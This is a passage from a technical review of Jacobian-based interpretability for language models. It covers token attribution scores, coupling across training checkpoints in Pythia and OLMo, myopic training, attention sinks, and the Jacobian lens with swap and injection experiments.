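For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found a relative error of about $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers and $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports an error below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit numbers. The error shrinks as precision increases, so it comes from rounding, as the algebra predicts. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian blocks by the embeddings gave a result far from the real output.

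The detached Jacobian reproduces the current output, while the ordinary Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change. The Swish activation function is a simple example. It multiplies its input by a sigmoid, so an input of 2 gives $2 \times 0.881 = 1.762$. The detached Jacobian holds the sigmoid constant, so the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 recovers the output exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.091, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.182 instead. But if the input rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, while the detached slope predicts only 0.088.

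Freezing the attention weights also leaves out a token's effect on where the model attends. Suppose a head gives source 1 a weight of 0.8 and source 2 a weight of 0.2, and their values are 0 and 10. The output is 2, and the frozen sum attributes all of it to source 2. But without source 1, all the attention would go to source 2 and the output would be 10. The ordinary Jacobian includes this effect, since the output's derivative with respect to source 1's attention score is $0.8 \times (0 - 2) = -1.6$.

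The exact sum isn't unique either. In Llama's feed-forward networks, each hidden unit computes $\operatorname{sigmoid}(g)\, g\, u$, where $g$ and $u$ are linear functions of its input. If $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the result is 5.28. Golden freezes $\operatorname{sigmoid}(g)\,g$, which credits the whole output to $u$. Freezing $\operatorname{sigmoid}(g)\,u$ instead would also reproduce the output exactly, but would credit it all to $g$. If attention had brought $g$ from one source token and $u$ from another, the two methods would credit different tokens. The tiny reconstruction error therefore confirms that the calculation is right, but not that it divides credit correctly between tokens.

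### The leading directions of the detached Jacobian

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* examines the detached Jacobians of Llama 3.2 3B for a prompt about a bridge, which the model continues with "most". The leading output directions correspond to candidate next words, including "most" and "first". The leading input directions correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens that have no clear connection to the prompt.

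The paper extends the analysis to 100 short phrases with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. For 21 phrases, the leading output direction gave similar lists of common words in both models. After "To see", for example, both lists included "the", "a", "an" and "what". The matrices have very few important directions. For the first token, the sum of the squared singular values was on average 1.06 times the largest squared value in Llama and 1.01 times in Qwen.

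In a pilot experiment, the detached Jacobian for "The Golden Gate" changed the continuation of unrelated prompts. The paper multiplied the new prompt's embeddings by the stored Jacobian matrices and mixed the result into a middle layer. With this change, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper gives one such example for each of three models. These examples suggest that the matrices carry the content of the original prediction, but they don't test whether the method attributes the prediction to the right source tokens.

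Circuit tracing also uses frozen Jacobians. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) connects features (learned directions in the feed-forward networks) across layers and positions. It scores each connection by multiplying the vector the earlier feature writes by the frozen Jacobian and then by the vector the later feature reads. These scores therefore also leave out changes in attention.

### A score for every token at every layer

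*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* starts from hidden states inside the model instead of the embeddings. Let $H^{(\ell)}_{ts}$ be the Jacobian block from the vector of token $s$ at layer $\ell$ to the logits at the target, after subtracting their mean. The score is

$$\kappa_{\ell,s} = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(H^{(\ell)\top}_{ts}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)H^{(\ell)}_{ts}\right).$$

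If the starting point is the embeddings, this would be the full sum, of which Fisher Scope keeps one term. At later layers, each vector already mixes information from several tokens, so a high score means that the prediction depends on the information stored at that position, which may have little to do with the word there.

The experiments used ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters and text from three public collections. In the first experiment, the quadratic formula predicted the KL divergence well when random changes to the hidden states were of moderate size. The smallest changes produced too little divergence to measure reliably. The ordinary gradient alone predicted changes in the loss on the actual next token nearly as well as the gradient and quadratic term together. In another experiment, changes along the most sensitive directions had effects orders of magnitude larger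 than changes of the same size along the remaining directions.

Only the pruning experiment tests whether the score $\kappa$ ranks token positions usefully. The experiment skipped layer updates for the 5 to 30 percent of positions with the lowest scores and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Pruning by $\kappa$ did far less damage than random pruning. It did about as much damage as pruning by attention, and slightly less in several settings. The paper notes that simpler gradient scores can also be highly competitive. A position may still matter even if a layer can skip its update, because later tokens can still read its existing vector.

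The other two applications concern compression. Using dimensions' effect on the output to choose how many to keep in each layer helped several small and medium models, but it helped less in some larger ones. A related penalty for training compressed models lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, in 27 of 42 matched comparisons, but on average it made results worse for one of the three training objectives. This penalty passes each hidden vector directly to the output layer, so it involves no influence between positions and provides no evidence about $\kappa$ as a score for tokens.

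### Sensitivity, contribution and position

In a language model, the tokens that a prediction is most sensitive to may not be the ones that contributed most to it. For example, suppose the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but $x_1$ contributes 0.3 and $x_2$ contributes 5.

A small change in the embedding of "deceive" alters the logit of "truthful" more than an equally small change in the embedding of any other word in the prompt. This doesn't show that "deceive" raised the logit, or that the model would have predicted another word without it. Rerunning the prompt with "deceive" replaced by "mislead", and then by an unrelated verb, would test both claims.

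Early tokens can also score high regardless of their content. In the Brownian series, the first tokens scored high, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention sink. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the first token had the largest singular values in every model shown. The theory of deep causal models predicts a similar bias towards early tokens. A high score near the beginning of a prompt therefore means little without a comparison. Maiorca and colleagues subtracted the average for each relative position, and the same correction would work for maps of single predictions if researchers computed the average over many unrelated prompts.

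### Tests that remove tokens

In a revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether removing the highest-scoring tokens affects the prediction most. They used 1,000 English passages from LAMBADA, whose last words are hard to guess without the wider context, and 1,000 German texts with English translations from the IWSLT2017 collection. For each of six models, they replaced the embeddings of the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the correct word's log-probability. The table gives the combined result for four of the twelve settings, where more negative values are better.

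| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Input times gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

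The best Scope beat the best older method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 settings. Of the other two, one comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma 3 4B. All gradient methods did far better than chance, so sensitivity to small changes helps find tokens whose removal matters.

The differences between the gradient methods are much smaller. In the ten wins, the margin was 0.03 to 0.16. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, multiplying the input by the gradient achieves 96 percent of the best Scope's improvement over random removal. Semantic Scope, the score used in the "truthful" example, beat both older methods in only six of the twelve settings. The significance tests also slightly favour the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods using the same results they then tested.

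They suggest that Gemma's architecture may explain the exception. Gemma 3 has five layers with a limited attention window for every layer that can attend to the whole text, which could alter how gradients reach distant source words. But the exception disappeared when they replaced the removed tokens with a padding token instead of zeros. A Scope was then best or tied for best in all twelve settings, although the gradient methods performed almost equally well on Gemma 3 1B. The exception may therefore depend on how the test removes tokens as well as on the model.

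Fisher and Temperature Scope did well without using the correct word, even though the test measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that likely predictions depend on the same tokens that shift the whole distribution. Another explanation is that removing these tokens disrupts the text so badly that almost any prediction gets worse. Comparing the drop in probability for the correct word with the drop for other plausible words would help distinguish these explanations. The benchmark also lacks an attention-based method, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention with learned head weights predicted the effects of removal better than gradients did.

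Removing a token changes the input substantially, so a first-order prediction of the effect can be inaccurate. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives to reduce this error. If the errors are similar for all tokens, the tokens can still be ranked correctly, which may be why gradients do well in removal tests even where their estimates of the size of each effect are wrong.

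Other benchmarks show that the ranking of methods varies with the model, the task and the test. *ICE* (2026) evaluated seven models in six languages. For LFM2 in French, gradient scores were 73.4 percent faithful and attention scores 59.6 percent, but for Qwen in German, attention scores were slightly more faithful than gradient scores, at 82.7 and 80.4 percent. In every language, the results also depended on how the test altered the text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its own method with gradients and attention on Llama 3.1 8B. All the older methods did much worse on film reviews, where many words together express the sentiment, than on tasks where a few words contain the answer.

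Some tests can also favor a method just because its scores are higher overall. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that when a test uses each token's score as its probability of staying in the text, higher scores keep more of the text and can make the method appear more faithful. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the same share of tokens for every method. A more basic problem is that there is no ground truth for how much credit each token deserves. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) acknowledges this in its comparison of attribution methods.

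In a long answer, the prompt also affects later tokens indirectly, through the tokens the model has already generated. For example, a number in the prompt may determine an intermediate result, which then determines the final answer. Once the intermediate result is part of the text, a single row of the Jacobian treats it as a separate source and omits the prompt's effect on it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds these indirect effects by linking the rows of successive generated tokens. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, linked rows outperformed single rows in all 40 removal tests on two question-answering datasets, by 11 percent on average. On mathematics problems, where answers depend more on intermediate steps, the average improvement was 16 percent.

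## Training checkpoints: how the dependencies develop

Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but random weights, shows which dependencies the model learned in training. To find out when a dependency appeared, and whether it appeared gradually or suddenly, researchers follow one model through its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

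The published results differ in design and in the kind of Jacobian block they use:

| Result | Model | Stages compared | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-coupling | several | untrained and trained | token to itself |
| Context coupling | several | untrained and trained | one token to another |
| Coupling across depth | Pythia 6.9B and 12B | steps 128 to 143,000 | token to itself |
| Agreement with other models | Pythia-410M | 28 checkpoints | none, attention totals only |
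| Cancellation between heads | Pythia-410M | steps 0 to 143,000 | one token to another, within a layer |
| Rank of the composed Jacobian | OLMo 3 7B | 3 checkpoints | token to itself |

### Coupling in the Pythia models

The claim that coupling between tokens emerges with training is based on comparing trained and untrained models. In the plots by Aubry and colleagues, trained models show self-coupling and, for some token pairs, context coupling, while untrained models show neither. They didn't plot either kind at intermediate checkpoints. The difference between trained and untrained models is also expected, because the plots compare two layers, whose random weights are independent before training.

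They did follow coupling across depth, which compares how different layers process the same position. Pythia suits this because its developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling was low at first and rose roughly with the logarithm of the training step, so each doubling of training added about the same amount. If this held exactly, half of the rise between steps 128 and 143,000 would be complete by about step 4,300, or 3 percent of the way through training. Maps of Pythia 12B at steps 1, 4,000 and 143,000 show that coupling became strongest between adjacent layers.

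The coupling score probably rises because the blocks become better aligned, not because its floor (its value for unaligned blocks) rises. With the ten leading singular vectors used here, the floor should start near 0.68, because the largest singular values of a big random matrix are nearly equal, and it should fall as training makes the spectrum steeper.

Aubry and colleagues suggest that the rise slows because coupling makes further training harder. If all layers share the same directions, $L$ layers multiply a gradient by $(1+\sigma)^L$ along a direction with singular value $\sigma$. They write that gradients grow if $\sigma$ is above 1 and decay if it is below 1. But singular values are never negative, so by this formula no gradient decays. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the 36 layers they list for Pythia 12B, the gradient grows 31-fold, while with $\sigma = 0$ it stays the same. This difference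 between directions could still slow training. But the formula also assumes that each layer's input and output directions match, which the measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts contradict.

### Coupling and accuracy in vision transformers

Aubry and colleagues also trained three vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The models have 24 layers and differ in how often training skips layers at random. At 11 checkpoints from epoch 50 to 550, they compared coupling on the training images with accuracy on the test images. A linear fit between the two gave an $R^2$ of 0.93.

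The fit has 33 points, 11 checkpoints from each of three models, but points from the same training run aren't independent. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate across these points even if neither affects the other. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of the epoch. Over the same 11 checkpoints, the epoch number alone would then predict accuracy with an $R^2$ of 0.90, and so would the total electricity used in training.

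A more informative test would compare many models at the same epoch, or check whether coupling rises fastest when accuracy does. The same caution applies to the Pythia models, where Aubry and colleagues note that coupling and accuracy grow at similar rates. Their correlation between coupling and benchmark scores avoids this problem because it uses fully trained models.

### The shared profile in Pythia-410M

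Trained models largely agree on marginal attention, the total attention each token receives. Maiorca and colleagues examined when this agreement develops, using 28 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 60 passages of up to 512 tokens. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's marginal attention with the average across four finished models from other families, after removing the effect of position. They also measured the loss in bits per character, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each character.

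Agreement stayed near zero until the loss fell below 2.51 bits per character, the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. Agreement then rose quickly and was close to its final value of 0.84 by step 8,000, less than 6 percent of the way through training. The loss kept falling after that, but the profile changed very little.

A bigram model predicts from the current token alone, so the timing suggests that the profile forms when Pythia begins to use context. But this bigram model is a weak reference because Maiorca and colleagues fitted it to only 440 passages, in which most possible pairs of tokens never occur. Pythia learns from far more text and could get below 2.51 just by having better statistics on pairs. A bigram model fitted to Pythia's own training data would show more precisely when the use of context begins.

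The experiment tracks attention totals, which leave out value lengths, as a proxy for influence. In a fully trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention without value lengths had a correlation of 0.534 with influence. The correlation in partly trained models is unknown. The experiment also uses the loss as a proxy for the distance between two models' logits, which Theorem 1 concerns but Maiorca and colleagues did not measure at these checkpoints. The result comes from one model and one training seed, and has no error margins.

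They also computed some actual Jacobian blocks between positions while Pythia-410M trained, to check whether the contributions of different heads cancel. For the value pathway within a layer, they divided the norm of the combined block by the sum of the norms of the heads' separate blocks. With 16 heads per layer, this ratio would be $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ if the heads' blocks were orthogonal and had equal norms. It rose from 0.262 at step 0 to 0.382 at the end of training, but stayed within 5 percent of the value that orthogonal blocks with the heads' actual norms would give.

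The heads' contributions therefore remained nearly orthogonal but became less equal. The value for orthogonal heads rose from 0.262 to 0.392, equivalent to going from about 15 equally strong heads to between 6 and 7, so the connection between two tokens came to depend on fewer heads. If different token pairs rely on different heads, context coupling within a layer may fall during training while coupling between layers rises. No study has measured whether this happens.

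### Propagation through depth in OLMo 3

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the open model OLMo 3 7B at step 0, step 471,000 and step 1.41 million. They multiplied the average Jacobians of all 32 layers and computed the effective rank of the product,

$$\operatorname{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while singular values of 10 and 1 give 1.06.

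The effective rank fell from about 326 at step 0 to about 42 at the last checkpoint. This is a factor of about eight, not the two orders of magnitude stated in the paper. A table in the appendix gives 55.5 for the last checkpoint, which would make the fall a factor of about six. The true fall may be larger, because the calculation keeps at most 512 singular values, so the effective rank can't exceed 512. This limit affects the untrained model most, since its singular values are nearly equal.

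Much of the fall comes from the way trained layers turn one direction into another. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 1, but its effective rank is only 1.001, because the strong link from the second coordinate to the first dominates everything else. Without the 10, it is the identity matrix and has an effective rank of 2. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the corresponding part of every layer's Jacobian and left the eigenvalues unchanged. This raised the effective rank of the trained OLMo from 55.5 to 314 but made little difference in the untrained model. Random matrices of the same norm in place of the removed part gave 349, so the low rank depends on the learned structure of this part as well as its size.

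Training also produced some alignment between neighbouring layers. With the skip connection left out, the overlap between one layer's output directions and the next layer's input directions was exactly at chance at step 0. By step 471,000 it was above chance in the middle layers, and at the end of training it averaged nearly four times chance. This overlap differs from the coupling between adjacent layers in Pythia 12B. It may be specific to OLMo, because Llama 3.1 8B shows almost none.

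Each token went through the layers without context, so all these Jacobians lie within one position, and applying the result to token pairs requires inference. When attention carries a small change from an earlier token to the target in an early layer, the change must still pass through the target's remaining layers to affect its final state. If those layers together have an effective rank of 42, most of the 4,096 directions in which the change could arrive have little effect. The earlier token can then alter the target's final state in only a few dozen independent ways, however much attention it receives.

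The channel's width depends on the layer at which the change arrives. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank is 6.7 through all 32 layers but about 436 through the last layer alone, so information that arrives late avoids most of the bottleneck. The important directions may also differ between texts, in which case a model could pass on many more kinds of information across a corpus than within one passage. If the bottleneck does apply to real texts, the output directions of end-to-end blocks with a fixed target should become more similar during training. Computing those blocks at successive checkpoints would test this.

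### No map of all token pairs over training

No published study maps the Jacobian blocks for all pairs of tokens in a text across training checkpoints. Ostrow and colleagues computed exact blocks on 96 prompts, which include six languages, program code and poems, but only for a lag of one token and only in four fully trained models.

The computing time is manageable for a small model. With eight random probes per target, estimating all the norms for 60 texts of 100 tokens at 28 checkpoints would take about 1.3 million backward passes. That would be about ten hours at the speed Liu and colleagues measured, 0.027 seconds per pass on a single graphics processor. Measuring coupling takes more passes per text because it requires the full blocks. Pythia-410M has vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens needs 102,400 passes per checkpoint. At the same speed, one text at 28 checkpoints would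 take just under a day.

A study comparing Jacobians across checkpoints would need a normalized measure of influence, such as each source position's share of the total. In Pythia 12B, Aubry and colleagues found that the lengths of the token vectors grow slowly with depth early in training and roughly exponentially with depth later in training, particularly in layers 5 to 20. Because of layer normalization, this growth alone could make raw Jacobian norms fall during training, even as the model comes to depend more on context.

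### Training without gradients between positions

Training itself uses the Jacobian blocks between positions. Let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the loss at target $t$, $y_t$ the final state there, and $\theta$ the weights of one layer, which all positions share. If $x_s$ is the vector at source $s$ after that layer, the use of the weights at $s$ contributes

$$\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial \theta}\right|_s = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial y_t}\, J_{ts}\, \frac{\partial x_s}{\partial \theta}$$

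to the gradient. When $s = t$, this term improves the prediction at the current position. When $s$ is earlier than $t$, it adjusts the computation at $s$ so that a later prediction improves.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested what models learn when trained without the terms in which $s$ is earlier than $t$, which they call myopic training. The forward pass stays the same, so each position can still attend to earlier tokens, but the backward pass treats the earlier tokens' states as constants. The model can therefore learn what to read from those states, but it can't learn to store something at one position because a later position will need it.

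"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" distinguishes two explanations for why earlier states are useful later. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features at one position specifically for later use. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token also happen to help later. If breadcrumbs are enough, myopic training, which doesn't train earlier states to reduce the loss at later positions, should do almost as well as ordinary training.

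An artificial task shows that pre-caching is possible. Each position receives a random number $x_n$. The model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers with probability $p$, and $x_n$ otherwise. An efficient solution computes each sine at its own position in the first layer, where it doesn't help with the current answer, and adds up the stored values in the second layer. With $p = 0.3$, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a normalized loss of 0.003, while one with myopic training reached 1.03. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. Even with $p = 0.01$, when most of the sines are never needed, the ordinary model reached 0.096.

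The difference was much smaller in natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a web search dataset:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, reading earlier states from a frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

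Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so myopic training achieves 94 percent of the benefit of context. A model that concentrates on the next token while another model supplies the earlier states can gain only 0.02 (third row), so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. On longer texts from books, the myopic model was slightly better at the start of a sequence and fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew. Because the training sequences were 64 tokens long, these results don't show whether preparation matters more over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

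For Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size from 70 million parameters upward. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. However, they started from finished checkpoints and trained for another 640 million tokens, about 0.2 percent of the original training. The models had already learned their features with gradients between positions, so the experiment measures how much they lose when those gradients stop. Myopic training from scratch could give a larger gap.

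*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a task that a two-layer model can learn with ordinary training but not with myopic training. The first half of each sequence is random. In the second half, the model must predict the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. The first layer has to mark the tokens that come right after an "A" so that the second layer can find them. During the first half, these marks don't help with the next prediction, so the model learns to compute them only through gradients from later positions.

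Rofin and colleagues also split the gradient for a feature at a given layer and position into three parts. The direct part comes from the next prediction and passes through the feature. The pre-cached part also passes through the feature but comes from later predictions. The shared part doesn't pass through the feature, but can still shape it because all positions use the same weights. At every step of a training run, they estimated how much each part moved a feature towards its final form, then added up the estimates.

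They applied the method to OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the contribution of each part:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
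| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next moves, the pre-cached part makes a small but clear contribution, and the shared part makes a larger one. Gradients between positions could still be important overall, because the shared part includes every path that avoids the chosen feature, even those from later predictions to other positions. For example, a feature could develop at one position through pre-caching and then appear at others because all positions use the same weights.

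Rofin and colleagues found that in a pretrained language model, the features with the most extreme effects on later tokens, high or low, often relate to formal material such as code. A variable name or an opening bracket in code can determine a token many positions later, so models may plausibly store information in advance when processing code.

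## Interventions: changing one position and watching the others

A Jacobian block describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, but claims about information flow concern finite ones. If a model uses the word "greatest" when it processes the rest of a passage, replacing that word should change the states at later positions. Thresholds and saturation can make the derivative small even when the replacement has a large effect, so testing this prediction requires replacing the word and recording the later states.

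Each intervention tests only one change, whereas a Jacobian block covers every direction at once. Editing a model's internal states can also produce combinations of states that no text would produce.

### One word replaced in Gemma 7B

In their work on attention sinks, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, two versions of a short biography of Shakespeare, changing "the greatest writer" to "the best writer" in the second. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so they could compare the states at every position and layer. The causal mask keeps the states before the changed word identical, so all the differences lie at or after it.

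They ran the comparison with and without the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. Without the marker, the replacement altered the later states much more. The evidence is a pair of heat maps for one pair of texts, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between texts or between words.

The proposed explanation is that the marker serves as an attention sink. Attention that goes to the marker can't go to other tokens. Because the marker comes first, it can't attend to later tokens, so its states don't depend on the rest of the text. Attention to the marker therefore carries no information about the replaced word.

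Suppose a head gives the marker a weight of 0.8 and the replaced word a weight of 0.04. If the marker disappears and the other scores stay the same, the remaining weights grow fivefold, so the word's weight becomes 0.2. If every layer has these same weights, a path that uses attention twice carries 25 times as much of the change, and a path that uses it three times carries 125 times as much. Small reductions in mixing at each layer can therefore strongly limit how much a change spreads through a deep model.

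One head in Gemma's first layer shows how an attention sink can switch a head off. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the marker otherwise. In the example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere. Because the attention is saturated on the marker, the derivative could miss this behaviour.

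### Model size, context length and the missing marker

Barbero and colleagues predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts need stronger sinks. To test this, they ran three Llama 3.1 models on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts and counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. Uniform attention would give it an average weight of 0.07.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
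|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The order is as predicted, but depth, width and the number of heads all increase together in these models. A model with more heads may also have more specialized ones that are inactive on most texts.

To isolate the effect of context length, they trained their own models, each with about 120 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens and varied only the length of the training sequences. Sinks were almost absent at a length of 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths. The models reached similar validation losses, so the short-context models did well without sinks, but this doesn't show whether the long-context models could have done so too.

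Another set of runs, on 30 billion tokens, varied how the marker was used. Here a head counts as having a sink if its average attention weight on the first token is above 0.3.

| Training | Test input | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed marker | text alone | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Marker always first | marker and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |

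The first row shows that an ordinary token can serve as the sink, so the marker has no special role unless training gives it one. In the last row, a model that always saw the marker in training loses its sinks without it, but also becomes very bad at predicting text. If Gemma 7B breaks down in a similar way, general malfunction could explain why the effect of replacing a word spreads more widely without the marker. A cleaner experiment would leave the marker in place and gradually reduce the attention that heads can give it, while tracking both the loss and the spread of the change.

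### Competing accounts of attention sinks

According to the over-mixing account, sinks keep token states from becoming too similar. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's final states were more spread out around their mean with the marker than without it, and that the gap grew with prompt length.

The apostrophe head also fits a simpler account, in which a sink lets a head do nothing. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token still has to attend somewhere, and a token with a short value vector adds the least to the head's output. This account overlaps with the over-mixing account, because a head that does nothing also mixes nothing, but the two differ on why this is useful. Sinks are nearly absent in models trained with 128-token contexts. The simpler account gives no obvious reason for this, since heads in those models must also often have no relevant token,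 so the context-length runs favour the over-mixing account.

Other work traces attention sinks to unusually large activations and to particular directions in the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues treat this work as complementary to their own. It explains how heads single out the first token but does not establish whether sinks are useful or a by-product of training.

Preventing sinks during training would help distinguish these possibilities. If sinks are a by-product, the models should perform as well as ordinary ones. If sinks prevent over-mixing, the harm should grow with depth and context length, and token states should become more alike. If sinks only silence irrelevant heads, even a shallow model should perform worse, and the harm should come from the heads that are usually idle. Giving heads another way to output nothing wouldn't distinguish the last two accounts, since both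 predict that sinks would then become unnecessary.

### The Jacobian lens

Replacing a word changes the input in whatever direction separates the two embeddings. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead derived directions from Jacobian blocks and then tested them by intervention. These directions come from the Jacobian lens, the tool whose averaging Ostrow and colleagues analysed. For a state at layer $\ell$, it uses the mean of the blocks from that layer to the end of the model, over texts, sources and all targets at or after each source, to rank the words in the vocabulary:

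$$\bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,s,\,t \ge s}\left[\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W \operatorname{norm}(\bar J_\ell\, x)\big).$$

Here $W$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the final normalization. The single matrix $\bar J_\ell$ stands in for all the remaining layers. Each word in the vocabulary has a lens vector, its row of $W\bar J_\ell$. To first order, moving a state along this vector raises the word's average logit at the current and later positions.

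For its main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and took the derivative of the second-to-last layer instead of the last. Each text has 8,256 blocks, so the mean covers about 8.3 million. Averaging also saves computation because each backward pass can start from the sum over all targets, so $d$ passes are enough for a whole text.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The older logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to a middle-layer state, is the special case in which $\bar J_\ell$ is the identity. It works in late layers but less well in earlier ones. Even with the Jacobian lens, readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly meaningless.

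### Swaps, injections and ablations

A readout doesn't show that the model uses the direction it names. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two words in a state $x$. With their lens vectors as the columns of $V$, they computed the coordinates $c = V^{+}x$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and replaced the state by

$$x' = x + V\big(\operatorname{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

If the two vectors are the first two coordinate axes, the state $(3, 1, 5)$ becomes $(1, 3, 5)$. Everything outside the two directions stays the same.

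Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to a question about the number of legs on the web-spinning animal from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, replacing that step with a random alternative from the same category produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54 percent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate word. If the intermediate swap had worked only because the vector for "ant" happens to contain some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

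They also tested whether the lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. They estimated a vector for each concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a combination of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance in one experiment and about 10 to 15 percent in the other.

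| What they swapped | Naming an item the model had chosen: new item in top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of the causal effect therefore comes from a small part of the representation. The result is less surprising for the naming task, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. The two-step questions are a stronger test, since the swapped word is not the answer.

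The same directions can also affect answers to different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps ranked the right answer for the new concept first, rising to 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept was weakly present in the lens, especially with numbers.

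All these swaps changed every token position at once, so they show what a direction does but not which token's state mattered. An injection experiment comes closer to testing a link between positions. Gurnee and colleagues added a word's lens vector throughout the user's message and later asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. With "lightning", the model named the concept when asked but didn't produce the word earlier in its answer.

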